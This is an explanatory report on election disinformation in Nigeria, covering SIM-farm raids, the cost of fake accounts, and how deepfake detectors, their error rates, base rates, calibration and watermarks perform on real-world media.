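The best-documented comparison is SIMCARTEL, a European operation in October 2025 against a company in Latvia that rented out phone numbers. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* reports that officers seized five servers and 1,200 SIM boxes containing 40,000 SIM cards, and took over the two websites where the company sold its service. Customers could rent numbers from more than 80 countries and use them to register with more than 160 online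 services.

Latvian police estimate that the service helped people open about 50 million accounts. The cards in the boxes can't account for that many, because opening one account per number on each of 160 services would give the 40,000 numbers a total of 6.4 million. The company must have used many more cards over time. Consistent with this, Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that police also seized hundreds of thousands of other SIM cards.

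Fraudsters cheated at least 3,200 people in Latvia and Austria out of nearly €5 million. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists the schemes, including fake shops, false investment sites and WhatsApp messages from people posing as sons or daughters who urgently needed money. None of the listed schemes is political. A customer could have used some of the accounts for political messages without the company knowing or caring, but the investigators have not reported this.

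The operation involved 26 searches by a joint team from Latvia, Austria and Estonia, with help from Finland and two European agencies, and led to seven arrests. Latvian police detained five suspects over the service. One was placed in custody and the other four remained free under restrictions. The police published the number of devices, the websites, the sums frozen and the sections of the criminal code under which they opened proceedings. Nigeria's police have published nothing comparable about the raids they mentioned in November.

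The announcements from Latvia and Eurojust do not give the number of accounts closed. This matters because accounts are stored on the platform's servers, so one that a customer bought in September would keep working after police seized the SIM boxes in October.

Latvian police had to connect the equipment to crimes such as money laundering, whereas Britain has made it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. The UK government said offenders would face an unlimited fine in England and Wales. The Home Office's guidance on the new rules, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026), also covers legitimate uses of devices that hold several SIM cards. A law like this makes it easier to get a conviction after a raid, since prosecutors do not need to find a victim. It would also give police a simple reason to enter a campaign office.

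### What a raid stops

A raid on a farm that runs accounts stops the posting, at least until someone who knows the passwords signs in from another phone. To prevent that, police would have to quickly give the platform a list of the accounts. The list may be more useful than the handsets, and customer records could be more useful still because they might show who ordered the posts. But payments are often hard to trace. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid their suppliers in cryptocurrency and could reliably trace only four of ten transactions from end to end.

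Lost accounts are cheap to replace. The University of Cambridge puts the average global price of a verification on Meta's platforms at $0.08, so a customer who lost 1,000 Facebook accounts could verify replacements for about $80. Prices in Nigeria may differ, but the customer can buy elsewhere, and few readers will notice that an account posting about Nigerian politics was registered abroad.

WhatsApp is different because other users can see an account's number, and the country code shows where it is from. Someone who wants to pass as a Nigerian voter there therefore needs a Nigerian number. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but they found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They think demand for local numbers caused the rise. If they are right, raids on Nigerian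 SIM farms would do most good against fake WhatsApp accounts, which are among the more expensive kinds at $1.02 each.

But a lot of what spreads on WhatsApp comes from real people. Ten party volunteers who each post a voice note in five groups of 200 members can reach up to 10,000 phones without fake accounts. The large numbers of likes and comments that farms mainly produce also matter much less in a private group, where people mostly trust a message because a cousin or colleague sent it.

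Dubawa describes a deepfake from June 2025 that nobody needed to pay angry people to share. Days after gunmen killed more than 100 people in Yelwata, in Benue State, a video in the style of a news broadcast showed soldiers guarding cattle there while a presenter said that the army cared more about cows than people. A woman from the town, who was understandably angry, saw it on Facebook in Abuja and sent it to an acquaintance who checked such claims. By then it had already moved from WhatsApp to Telegram.

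Raids on phone farms can't stop paid adverts either, because the advertiser pays Meta and Meta's own system shows the fake to users. Suleiman (2026), in *Meta policies fail as scam ads, deepfakes impersonating Nigerian public figures litter Facebook*, reported in October that fraudulent adverts had flooded the platform although Meta's rules forbid them, and that some targeted Nigerians. Such adverts are cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on adverts from fake accounts they had bought and got 206,234 views across several platforms. Meta could stop such an advert by rejecting it, whereas police would have to find an advertiser who may not be in Nigeria.

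### Influencers and foreign money

An influencer with a large following does not need a phone farm. On 10 July 2025, an X account called Sarki posted an AI image of Peter Obi having tea with Sani Abacha, the general who ruled Nigeria in the 1990s. Earlier that day, Obi had denied ever meeting Abacha. Dubawa reported that the image had about 134,000 views by 18 July. It described Sarki and a second account, which made a video from the picture, as active political influencers. Sarki's profile advertised a "Reputation builder and seller". Obi's supporters blamed a rival camp.

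That profile suggests the account was for hire, but Dubawa does not show that anyone paid for the Obi image. Enthusiasm can explain a lot of this material. Dubawa attributes the 2023 deepfakes in which Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump appeared to endorse Obi mainly to loosely organised supporters who wanted to outshine their rivals online. Police cannot tell paid posts from unpaid ones by looking at them, because the evidence of payment would be in a bank transfer or a private conversation. Seizing an influencer's phone might uncover that evidence, but it would also mean arresting a well-known political influencer during a campaign.

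Dubawa is more definite about foreign money, saying Russia sends guidelines and payments to residents and influencers in Africa. They produce the content themselves so that it looks local and gets past the platforms' moderators. Dubawa also says Iran has used proxy accounts in Nigeria. In *The Raging Information Battle in Nigeria*, Duerksen (2026) finds that foreign actors are running manipulative campaigns there to erode trust and deepen divisions.

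## How detectors work and what 99% accuracy would mean

The police use raids against the accounts that spread fakes, and say they also have software that detects the fakes themselves with 99% accuracy. They have not explained how the software works, but most detectors work in roughly the same way, and false alarms can be calculated the same way for all of them.

### Training on genuine and fake examples

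*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that a detector estimates whether the statistical patterns in a file look more like those of real media or synthetic media. Developers usually collect thousands of genuine files and thousands of fakes, label each one, and train a neural network to find the differences, rather than writing rules by hand. The network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a file, such as the pixels of a picture, and produces a single score.

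At first the scores are close to random. After each batch of examples, the training software compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, fakes tend to get high scores and genuine files low ones.

A network can memorise its examples, so developers have to test it on other files. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) trained 32 designs on three collections of videos, which gave them 95 usable detectors. They then tested the detectors on videos outside the training material.

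The network learns anything that separates the two groups, including things that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose all the genuine pictures came from phones and all the fakes from a website that saves files in a different format. The network could get a near-perfect score by recognising the format, and then fail on a fake that someone forwarded on WhatsApp. A test with more files from the same two sources would not reveal the problem. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a detector may learn how people handled the files or built the dataset.

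### Traces in pictures, video and sound

Many image generators make a small, coarse version of a picture and then enlarge it. Enlarging can leave a faint, regular pattern that the eye misses but software can find by separating the picture into coarse and fine detail. Early detectors relied on such patterns. According to Jia and colleagues, the patterns were often specific to one generator design, so a detector could recognise pictures from that design well but do poorly on others.

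Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Some detectors pass a picture through a diffusion model and compare the result with the original, because the model tends to reproduce generated pictures more closely than photographs. Others compare neighbouring pixels or look for the faint noise that a camera's sensor leaves in a photograph.

A face swap leaves different evidence because the software has to fit a new face into an existing picture, which can warp the face or leave a visible join. Most forgers then smooth the edges, match the colours and compress the file again. Gazis and colleagues note that this hides the obvious marks but may add others, such as unusual compression patterns.

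Video gives a detector more to check. A fake face may flicker or change slightly from frame to frame, blink at odd times, or move its lips out of step with the words. Some detectors look for a pulse, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. But *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) reports that newer generators remove most of the flicker and can imitate blinking and pulse. Other programs generate the whole scene, so a detector that examines only faces checks a small part of what might be false.

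The software also needs a rule for combining the scores it gives each frame. Averaging them can miss two altered seconds in a three-minute clip. If the software instead flags a video whenever any frame looks fake, it has 1,500 chances to wrongly flag a genuine one-minute clip at 25 frames per second.

Many audio detectors convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Cloned speech may have unusually smooth pitch, missing breaths or no room echo. Voice notes are difficult to check because messaging apps compress speech, removing fine detail that may include these signs. Yoruba uses pitch to distinguish words, so a detector trained only on English might mistake normal Yoruba pitch patterns for signs of cloning, or miss a clone that gets them wrong.

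### From a score to a verdict

The network's raw output can be any number. A standard formula converts it to a confidence score between 0 and 1, which many detectors show as a percentage. Somebody must then choose a threshold, and the software flags every file that scores above it.

Besides accuracy, which counts genuine and fake items together, four measures describe a detector's results:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes that it flags.
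- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of fakes among all the items it checks.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are fake.

An officer with a flagged video in front of him needs to know the precision. The police announced the accuracy.

Raising the threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more missed fakes, as Google explains in its machine-learning course, and lowering it does the reverse. The same software can have very different error rates depending on this one setting. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) fixes the false positive rate at 1% and reports how many fakes the detector still catches, because false alarms on genuine media are a burden for a platform's moderators. A false alarm would do more harm to a person whom the police arrested over a genuine recording.

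A bad threshold can also make a good detector inaccurate. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, DRCT was the best open-source detector at ranking fakes above genuine pictures, but it missed many fakes because its default threshold was too high. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) improved existing detectors by adding one correction to the raw output, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold. Calculating the correction required a small sample of labelled files from the new setting. For the police, that would mean Nigerian pictures, videos and voice notes whose origin they already knew.

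### Why the base rate matters

Suppose "99%" means the software is right about 99% of fakes and 99% of genuine items, and officers run it on 100,000 items, of which 1% are fake. It flags 990 of the 1,000 fakes. It also flags 1% of the 99,000 genuine items, which is another 990, so half of the flagged items are genuine.

With p for the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

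The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Fakes in 100,000 items | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

Its accuracy is 99% in every row.

Nobody has measured the base rate for Nigerian political media. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) treats 1% as a plausible rate of AI images in a general stream of content. The share that could mislead a voter would be smaller, because many AI images are jokes or adverts.

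When fakes are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. Jia and colleagues consider a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. At a 1% base rate, its precision is about 48%, close to the 50% for the detector in the table, although it misses ten times as many fakes. Reducing the false positive rate of the detector in the table from 1% to 0.1% would raise its precision from 50% to 91%.

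The rarity of fakes can change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compares a combination of several image detectors with a single one. The combination's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, so if 1% of images were fake, about 87% of its alerts would be false, compared with about 43% for the single detector.

Accuracy alone can make a useless tool look good. If 1% of items are fake, a program that labels everything genuine is 99% accurate but never finds a fake. Likewise, a program that labels everything fake would score 79% on *VendorBench-100*, because 79% of its pictures are fake. On a set with that mix, a detector could be 99% accurate and still wrongly flag nearly 5% of genuine pictures as fake. If police then used it where 1% of items were fake, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

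Ncube wrote that the police have tools they claim "spot deepfakes with 99% accuracy". That figure may not be accuracy in this sense, and could mean only that the tools catch 99% of fakes. A catch rate doesn't count genuine files wrongly flagged as fake, so a program that flagged every file would score 100%.

### What a 99% confidence score means

A high confidence score, like the 99% for the Ado-Ekiti picture, is not evidence of accuracy. A program could print "99% AI-generated" for every file, and its scores would be useless for telling real pictures from fake ones. The phrase is also easy to misread as meaning that AI made 99% of the picture.

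People can treat a detector's score as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which 90% of the files that score 0.9 should be fake. Developers can check this by running the detector on files of known origin and counting the fakes among those that score around 0.9. If only 60% are fake, the detector is overconfident, and the developers can fit a correction that lowers a score of 0.9 to nearer 0.6.

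Biswas found that such corrections work well if the developers have labelled examples from the generator in question. Corrections fitted on familiar material failed on unfamiliar generators, and failed worst where the detector was already bad at telling fakes from genuine files. This is a serious problem before an election because a forger can use a generator that appeared last month, and the score would then be least reliable just when an officer had little other evidence.

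When Postiglione and colleagues tested 95 detectors, the detectors' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. On videos of people doing everyday things at home, their average confidence was 81.5% when they were right and 79.8% when they were wrong. Human viewers averaged 90.1% when right and 76.7% when wrong, so their confidence was a much better guide.

Even a well-calibrated score depends on the base rate, which is the share of files that are fake. Suppose half the files in a test set are fake, and 99% of the files that score 99% are fake. Fakes are then 99 times as likely as genuine files to get that score. But where only 1% of files are fake, genuine files outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so a file with that score has a 50% chance of being fake, even if the files are otherwise just like those in the test.

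A second detector helps less than one might expect because, as Jia and colleagues point out, two apparently independent results can both be wrong at once. Detectors trained on the same public collections may make the same errors, so 99% from one and 97% from another should not count as two independent confirmations.

### How the police figure could be fair

Accuracy of 99% is believable for a narrow task. In the comparisons that Jia and colleagues compiled, the best image detectors reached 98.2% on one benchmark. If the police software only has to recognise face-swapped videos of the main presidential candidates, made with a few known programs, it may well be right 99% of the time.

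People may then wrongly apply the number to everything else. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the agency's complaint, the detector was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text. The agency alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. Text is a different problem from video, but police software could have the same weakness if it was tested on clear studio footage and officers used it on blurry WhatsApp clips.

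The police may also use the software only on files that someone already suspects, which would greatly raise the base rate. AI images accounted for two of the 12 claims that fact-checkers examined in Ekiti. If one in six submitted files were fake, the 99% detector's precision would be about 95%, and if half were fake it would be 99%. The Ekiti sample is far too small to rely on, but suspect files surely contain a higher share of fakes than ordinary posts do.

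The files people send in are probably harder to judge than those in test sets, because people send in files that are unclear, damaging or disputed, while test sets often consist of clean examples. Detectors could therefore have higher error rates on these files, even if a larger share of them are fake. That share might not be high if many of the files are genuine recordings that embarrassed politicians have denied.

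Human review could remove many of the remaining errors. Suppose reviewers clear 80% of the genuine items flagged in the 1% example and confirm 90% of the fakes. That leaves 891 fakes and 198 genuine items, which raises precision from 50% to 82%. Reviewers can use evidence that a detector does not have, such as the original file, other footage of the same event or a witness's account. Officers already assess the incidents that the police centre's election desks find, so this kind of review seems possible.

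There is good evidence that people and software make different mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues combined the judgments of their detectors and, separately, those of their 200 human participants. Only the detectors were confidently wrong about eight videos, all of them genuine videos that they had labelled fake. Only the people were confidently wrong about another 27, of which 22 were fakes that they had accepted as genuine. Averaging the two groups' judgments eliminated confident errors.

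An officer working alone would not get the same benefit. Each video in the experiment had about six human ratings on average, and individual participants were confidently wrong 17% to 19% of the time. The participants also judged the videos independently of the detectors. An officer who has just read "99% AI-generated" may find it hard to disagree, so it would be better for him to write down his own opinion first.

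If the software only decides which files officers examine first, even a precision of 50% could save them a lot of time, because half the files on a short list would be fake instead of one in a hundred. Jia and colleagues accept this use, but they think a score can be "far too weak for a public accusation".

### What the police would have to publish

The first details to publish are how many genuine and fake items the test set contained, where they came from, and whether any had also been in the training material. Results from small tests depend heavily on chance. If the software wrongly flagged one genuine item out of 100, its measured false positive rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 0.1% to more than 5%. At a 1% base rate, precision could therefore range from below 20% to above 90%.

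The police would need to report results for images, video and audio separately. If the software classified 900 images correctly but got 10 of 100 voice notes wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 99%. A figure for English speech would not cover Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba or Pidgin, so the police would also have to say which languages they tested and how many recordings they had in each.

The police would also need to name the generators that made the fakes and give the date of the test. A forger could read that list and choose a generator that isn't on it, so the police could instead publish the number of generators and the release date of the newest, and give the full list to an outside tester, such as a university.

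Finally, they would have to give the threshold, both error rates at that threshold, and the number of files the software did not classify. Leaving out difficult files can easily raise the reported accuracy. If a detector declined to judge 300 of 1,000 files and made seven mistakes on the rest, its developers could advertise 99% accuracy although it had labelled only 693 files correctly. Ho and colleagues also want anyone who reports precision to state the base rate used to calculate it.

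The FTC's final order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any accuracy claim when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence. The order does not bind Nigeria's police, but they could meet the same standard without revealing how their software works. For example, they could publish the results of a test on 4,000 WhatsApp voice notes in five languages, half of them cloned with eight named programs. The results might show that, at a threshold of 0.9, the software caught 97% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine notes. Readers could then calculate that if 1% of voice notes were fake, about two-thirds of the software's flags would be right, and an outside tester could repeat the test.

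## How detectors perform on media found online

Researchers have tested deepfake detectors on files that people had shared online, and most of the detectors did much worse than their laboratory results suggested. Nigeria's police have published no similar test of their own.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The best-known of these tests, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines posts that X users had flagged with files submitted to an app from TrueMedia.org, an American non-profit. The app assessed suspicious files for journalists and fact-checkers, and later for anyone. The test set has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. It includes 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English.

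Seven people labelled the files as real or fake. They looked for each file's original, read published fact-checks and searched for signs of AI, such as lip movements that did not match the words. They dropped any file they could not classify. The team's leader rechecked a sample and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. The researchers concluded that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy.

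The results include both accuracy and AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the score threshold for labelling a file fake.

| Type of media | Open detectors, older test sets (AUC) | Open detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 (AUC) | Best commercial detector (AUC) | Best commercial detector (accuracy) |
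|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

The open detectors, whose code anyone can download, performed close to chance. The researchers put the average fall in AUC at 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video, although the video scores in the table give about 41%.

The commercial detectors did better, but none of the 22 the team tried, from seven companies, reached 90% accuracy. The audio result is probably too high, because some of the labels depended on commercial detectors, the kind of product being tested. Where no source settled whether a recording was real, the team labelled it fake only if they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it.

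The best commercial image detector was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it caught only 71% of the fakes. About 63% of the images in the set were fake, so roughly a third of those it passed as genuine were also fake. A police officer could take a flag from such a tool fairly seriously, at least on similar material, but a pass would not prove that a picture is real.

The open detectors improved a lot when the researchers trained them on part of the new collection and tested them on the rest. The best audio model reached 86% accuracy and the best video model 75%, not far behind the commercial products. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data. If so, a few thousand labelled Nigerian clips might help the police more than a better-designed detector.

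### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political fakes, mostly American, that had circulated between 2018 and September 2025, using 232 images and 173 videos. The most accurate commercial tools on images were Reality Defender (93.5%) and Incode (91.1%), though Incode rejects pictures if it finds no face or only a very small one. AI or Not, which fact-checkers used on the Ado-Ekiti picture, scored 89.2%. Four of the nine image tools scored below 65%, although several companies in this market advertise accuracy above 98% or 99%.

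Most of the files were fake, so a program that labelled every file fake would have scored 86% on the images and 82% on the videos. Only four image tools scored higher than that. All three commercial video tools scored lower, with Incode at 77%, AI or Not at 75% and Hive at 45%. The set also had only about 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos, far too few to measure how often a tool labels a genuine file as fake.

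The same researchers also tested general-purpose chatbots. GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, had an AUC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos, and its video score was higher than any specialised tool's. But some chatbots can search the web, and fact-checkers had already written about many of these fakes. Finding an existing fact-check is useful, but a chatbot may do much worse on a new video that nobody has checked yet.

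Video generators have improved quickly since then. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made their own fakes for *DF26*, so it is a laboratory test, but it covers an obvious election fake: one person speaking at a podium, in a studio or straight to the camera. They compared 271 genuine clips with 2,420 clips from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Nine open research detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier set of face fakes, but 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

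Two of the nine detectors did worse on clips from commercial generators, such as Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, than on clips from open ones. One had an AUC of 0.35, which means that when given a genuine clip and a fake, it rated the genuine one as more likely to be fake about two times out of three. The commercial clips did not include official statements, so the comparison is not exact. People did little better, recognising 76% of the genuine clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. An officer who checks the software's result just by watching the video may therefore add very little.

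That main comparison covers research models, and a company that retrains its product every month should do better. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, BitMind tested the detector it sells. The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images and 0.822 on the videos, slightly above the best commercial results from the end of 2024. But when BitMind set the threshold to flag only 1% of genuine videos, the detector caught 24% of the fakes. At that threshold, if 1% of the videos police screened were fake, only about one in five flagged videos would be fake.

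The best tools are therefore good on images and much less reliable on video. If the police software were 99% accurate on the media Nigerians send each other, it would far outperform every product in these tests.

The police could test a detector on newer material without collecting any themselves. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 50,000 AI-generated images, videos and audio files that Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS assembled for evaluating detectors. Microsoft updated the collection in spring 2026.

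### What makes detectors fail

Chandra and colleagues tested some detectors as published and some after extra training on similar files. They searched the errors for features that made a wrong answer more likely.

| Feature of the file | Loss of accuracy, as published | Loss of accuracy, after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a diffusion model | 21% | 5% |
| Video with some faces altered and others real | 31% | 17% |
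| Video altered somewhere other than the face | 17% | 35% |
| Audio with background music | – | 18% |
| Audio with background noise | – | 8% |
| Audio in a language other than English | – | 7% |
| Silent stretch of audio | – | 35% |
| Image with text on it | – | 9% |

Extra training almost removed the problem with diffusion models because it included some of their output. BitMind's results also suggest that recent training matters. The company's April version raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.90 for images and from 0.86 to 0.94 for video on fakes from generators that were not in the November version's training data. For the vote on 16 January, the date of the police software's last update could matter as much as its original test score.

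Partial edits are harder to detect. Many video detectors analyze faces and classify a clip as either wholly real or wholly fake, so they can miss a change to one person in a group or to the object in someone's hand. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a doctored image of Nigerian officials at the Tokyo International Conference on African Development. Someone had used AI to replace only small regions of the image, and such changes are exceptionally difficult to detect.

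Harmless edits can cause the opposite error. In a court case against protesters in Georgia, a detector flagged a video as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and circled an important detail in red. Experts explained that these were ordinary edits. Clips on Nigerian WhatsApp often have captions, arrows and logos, so a detector that reacts to such additions would raise false alarms.

Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy a detector loses when a file passes through WhatsApp. BitMind's tests on compressed and shrunken images give a rough idea, since messaging apps also compress and shrink pictures. On one large set of face images, its detector's AUC was 0.936 for the originals, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. This means the chance of it ranking a genuine picture as more suspicious than a fake was about 6% for the originals, 15% after compression and 20%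 after shrinking.

Lin and colleagues also compressed, blurred and rotated their political images and videos, but most of the detectors' AUCs changed by less than a tenth. These files had already been through social media, and the first round of compression had probably caused most of the loss in quality that affects detection. A police laboratory would therefore gain more from finding the first upload than from getting a copy that had been forwarded one fewer time.

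Screenshots and re-recordings remove even more detail. *TRIED*, a paper on field cases by anlen and Wojciak, reports that a public detector labelled an AI image correctly, then called it authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution. Screenshots of AI images and recordings of AI audio can have the same effect. In 2025, analysts received a recording of a supposed WhatsApp conversation in which Bolivia's former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt an election. Someone had recorded it while it played on another device, so the copy may have lost traces that were in the original.

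Adding music is an easy way to hide an audio fake. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, it raised the share of fakes that detectors missed by 26%. Some open audio models accept only four seconds at a time, so the researchers cut longer recordings into pieces. A two-minute voice note would produce 30 verdicts, some of them on pauses, where detectors do worst.

### Nigerian voices and darker skin

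No public test appears to measure a detector's error rates on Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Pidgin or Nigerian English. The closest figure is the 7% loss on non-English audio, but it is an average over dozens of languages, and the detectors had extra training on similar material.

The data that developers use give little reason for confidence in detectors. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, examined 39 collections of real and faked speech. Twenty-five covered a single language, usually English or Chinese, and the collections did not record speakers' accents. Eight covered several languages, including one with 51, so they may well include some Nigerian speech. Many collections also reuse the same genuine recordings, so a detector can appear to pass a test on new material when it was trained on the same speakers or recording conditions.

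*SCDF*, an earlier paper by Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), compared detectors on speech in five languages and found that performance varied with the speaker's language, sex and age. That is a good reason to test detectors on Nigerian speakers, but we can't infer from it how large the errors would be.

Detectors lag behind forgers, who can already synthesize Nigerian voices. *Accent-Aware Text-to-Speech for Nigerian English* describes a system trained on recordings of Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa speakers, who each read aloud for one to six hours. To help computers understand Hausa and two other African languages, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) generated more than 2,500 hours of speech in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, for less than 1% of what real recordings would cost. The police could use the same methods to make fakes for a local test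 set fairly cheaply.

There is more evidence about faces, most of it from outside Africa. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), detectors correctly classified 87.6% of videos of white people and 81.6% of videos of African Americans, so their error rate was almost 50% higher for African Americans. These figures do not separate false alarms from missed fakes, and the gap could be different for Nigerian faces filmed on Nigerian phones.

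Unbalanced data are one likely cause. *Beyond Generation* (2026) notes that about 70% of the faces in FFHQ, a standard image collection, are white, and links such bias to more false alarms for under-represented groups. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) says that some detectors react to skin texture across the whole face, even in genuine photographs. One common detector design had an 8.3% gap between skin tones on a measure of unequal error rates.

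Its developers also report a method that shrinks such gaps, partly by giving each group equal weight in training. Across combinations of gender and skin tone, the gap was 1.46% with this method, compared with 12.1% and 9.5% for two detectors that other researchers had designed to be fair. Chandra and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of skin colour in their images, but their image detectors did so badly on everyone that a gap would have been hard to see.

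### The experience of WITNESS

Since March 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. WITNESS found that in 36% of the cases it analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result because of problems such as heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. The senders had been unable to resolve these files themselves, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary media.

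Several of the cases resemble Nigeria's situation. Darker skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. Before Ghana's last general election, a detector wrongly flagged an audio recording of the president, and the experts caught the error. Low-quality recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela led to inconclusive results. In Sudan, the tools could not process the local language of one recording, and they failed on a walkie-talkie recording because its frequency range differed from that of the speech in their training data.

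Free detectors can add to the confusion. In Mexico, journalists ran a photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original photograph as manipulated. The force's experts, who had better software, correctly identified the deepfake.

The tools were less accurate in cases involving Khmer and Libyan Arabic because their training data did not include those languages. The experts said several times that they did not know the local language or context of a case, so they had to rely on the tools' results and could not spot possible errors. Nigeria's police have an advantage here because they can find officers who speak Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin, and who would notice a phrase that a politician from Kano would not use.

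### Watermarks

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, while a watermark is a hidden signal that the AI tool adds on purpose. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image's pixels in a pattern too faint to see, which matching software can later look for. A match is usually much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because a camera would not normally produce the pattern.

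Two election fact-checks in June 2026 used this method. In Britain, a picture on X appeared to show thousands of people at a rally in Wigan against the Reform party before the Makerfield by-election. Full Fact's *Fake image of ‘anti-Reform’ rally in Wigan shared ahead of by-election* reports that it contained a SynthID watermark, which meant someone had made it with OpenAI's tools. In the United States, an image appeared to show a blue-haired person stuffing ballots into a box in California. For *Image of a blue-haired person does not show ‘California voter’ committing fraud*, Tuquero (2026) uploaded it to Google's Gemini, which detected that Google AI had "edited or generated" it. The image also had a visible Gemini logo in the corner.

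An officer with a phone could do the same check in a minute, without buying any software. The word "edited" matters, however, because using an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph may add a watermark to it. A campaign could do this deliberately to discredit a damaging picture. The watermark would prove that the tool had processed the file, but the event in the picture could still be real.

The absence of a watermark proves very little. Many generators do not add one, and someone who runs an open model on his own computer can skip that step. A program that looks for SynthID also won't find another company's watermark. Google designed SynthID to survive common changes such as cropping and compression, but heavier editing, or passing the picture through a second AI model, can weaken or remove it. Neither fact-check measured how much editing the watermark could withstand, and nobody seems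 to have tried hard to disguise the images in either one.

### How a careful check works

Both fact-checkers also had evidence that anyone could understand, and it would have made the images look very doubtful even if Google and OpenAI had used no watermarks. Full Fact compared the picture with the real town and found that the large square did not exist. A shopping centre in the image had been demolished, and some of the crowd held banners for a civil war re-enactment society. Real protests in the area had reportedly drawn about 60 people. Tuquero pointed to misspelt words on the ballot box and found no news reports of the incident.

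Suppose an election desk receives a video of a man in police uniform burning ballot papers, supposedly in Kano that morning. The officers should first ask the sender where it came from and try to get the earliest and clearest copy. A search for matching frames might show that the video is several years old, which would settle the matter without a detector. If they find no older copy, they can look for a watermark and run two or three detectors, noting the file's quality and any captions or music. They can also compare the buildings with photographs of the street, and call INEC's staff and the observers at the polling unit, because two people who were there at the time would be better evidence than any detector score.

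These steps can give conflicting results. If the detectors flag the clip as AI but a second person filmed the same fire from across the road, the detectors are probably wrong, and the officers should look for what caused the error, such as compression or an added logo. If the detectors don't flag the clip, but the building shown in it does not exist, the clip is probably fake.

A leaked phone call is much harder to check. There are no buildings to identify, the only witnesses may be the two people on the line, and both may have reasons to lie. Searching for earlier copies doesn't help if the recording is new. As anlen and Wojciak point out, fact-checkers may then have to rely mainly on detection tools, although noise, language and poor copies cause so much trouble for audio detection.

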